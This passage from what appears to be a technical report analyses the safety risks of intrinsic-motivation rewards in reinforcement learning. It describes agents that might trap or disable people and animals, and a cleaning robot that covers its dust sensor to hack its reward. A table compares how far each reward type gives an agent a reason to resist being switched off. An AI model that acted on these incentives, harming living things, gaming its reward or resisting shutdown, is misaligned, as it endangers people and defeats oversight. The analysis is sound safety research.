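People, animals and other machines are among the least predictable things in most environments. If a surprise-minimizing agent can affect them, the five premises apply to them just as they apply to falling blocks. Rhinehart and colleagues warned that surprise-minimizing robots might learn to trap or disable one another, or living things.

In another experiment by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, the agent shares an arena with a pet that wanders at random, and a lever opens or closes a fence that confines the pet but not the agent. When the reward counted only the entropy of the agent's own actions ($\beta = 0$), the agent left the fence open about half the time. When the reward gave equal weight to the entropy of what happens next, the agent kept the fence open nearly all the time, which they call a basic form of altruism.

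A surprise-minimizer would have the opposite incentive. If each half of the arena had 20 squares, the position of a free pet would have an entropy of about 5.3 bits and that of a confined pet 4.3 bits. Closing the fence would therefore reduce the agent's surprise by about 1 bit per step once its model had settled. The occupancy agent might not treat the pet well either. Its reward counts only how unpredictable the pet's movements are, so it might also make the pet run about in panic if it could.

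One reply is that people mostly follow routines when left alone, and interfering with them usually provokes surprising reactions. Interference would then cause the agent more surprise than tolerating them, and the third premise would fail. This is plausible for a weak agent that people can resist. But a more capable agent might find ways to interfere that cause less surprise, and a longer horizon would give it more time to make up for the initial surprise. Nothing in the reward itself protects people, so their protection depends on the agent's abilities.

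### Penalizing unusual behavior

Berseth and colleagues suggest that adding a penalty for surprise to a task reward might deter an agent from exploiting any loopholes in that reward, because an agent that exploits one will probably end up in unusual states.

How long the deterrent lasts depends on the model. Suppose a cleaning robot works normally for 100 steps and then covers its dust sensor, which gives it the maximum task reward. Its model counts normal and covered states, with one added to each count, and keeps learning throughout the episode. Covering the sensor for 100 steps produces 196 bits more surprise than continuing to work, or about 2 bits per step. If the robot leaves the sensor covered for 10,000 steps, the extra surprise is only about 805 bits, or 0.08 per step. The model comes to expect the covered state, so a small gain in task reward is then enough to outweigh the extra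 surprise.

A model that stopped learning after the first 100 steps would keep imposing a penalty of about 6.7 bits per step. This requires the designer to have a trustworthy record of normal behavior, and the penalty would also apply to good but unusual behavior, such as reacting to a fire. Earlier experiments give mixed support. Adding SMiRL's reward reduced falls in the walking task, but Han and colleagues' penalty for surprising transitions did not make their agents more cautious around a predator.

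### Danger and being switched off

Curious agents can put themselves in danger. In Berseth and colleagues' robot tasks, curious agents jumped off the cliff and the pedestal. Curiosity gives an agent a reason to avoid dying if death sends it back to familiar places, but only after it has learned what is fatal. In a simulation, it can learn this by dying thousands of times.

In *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study reinforcement learners that are guaranteed to end up acting optimally in any computable environment. They prove that, under an assumption about its environment, such an agent will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. To be sure that it isn't missing something better, the agent has to keep trying things, including some that it can't undo. The paper proposes an agent that leaves exploration to a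 mentor instead. The theorem doesn't cover most of the agents in this report, which have no such guarantee and may stop exploring when their bonus runs out.

The opposite concern is that an agent will protect itself too well. AI safety researchers worry that capable agents with almost any goal might gather resources and resist being switched off, because both would help them to reach the goal. The rewards in this report differ in how much they encourage this. Suppose that switching the agent off ends its rewards, and that it knows this:

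| Reward | Does the agent lose anything by being switched off? |
|---|---|
| Surprise minimization with yes-or-no features, as in Tetris | No, since every step costs something or nothing |
| Surprise minimization with bell curves | Yes, if its surroundings are calm enough to give positive rewards |
| Prediction error | Yes, as long as something remains unpredictable |
| Information gain | Yes, until there is nothing left to learn |
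| Empowerment or maximum occupancy | Yes, as long as it can still influence or choose anything |

The first two rows differ only in how the program measures probability, but this can decide whether the agent has a reason to stay on. Adding a constant to the reward at every step would have the same effect. By contrast, the maximum occupancy reward gives the agent a reason to stay on that doesn't depend on any task. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe this as an implicit survival instinct. Their agents collected only as much food as they needed to keep moving, but those grids contained nothing else to collect.
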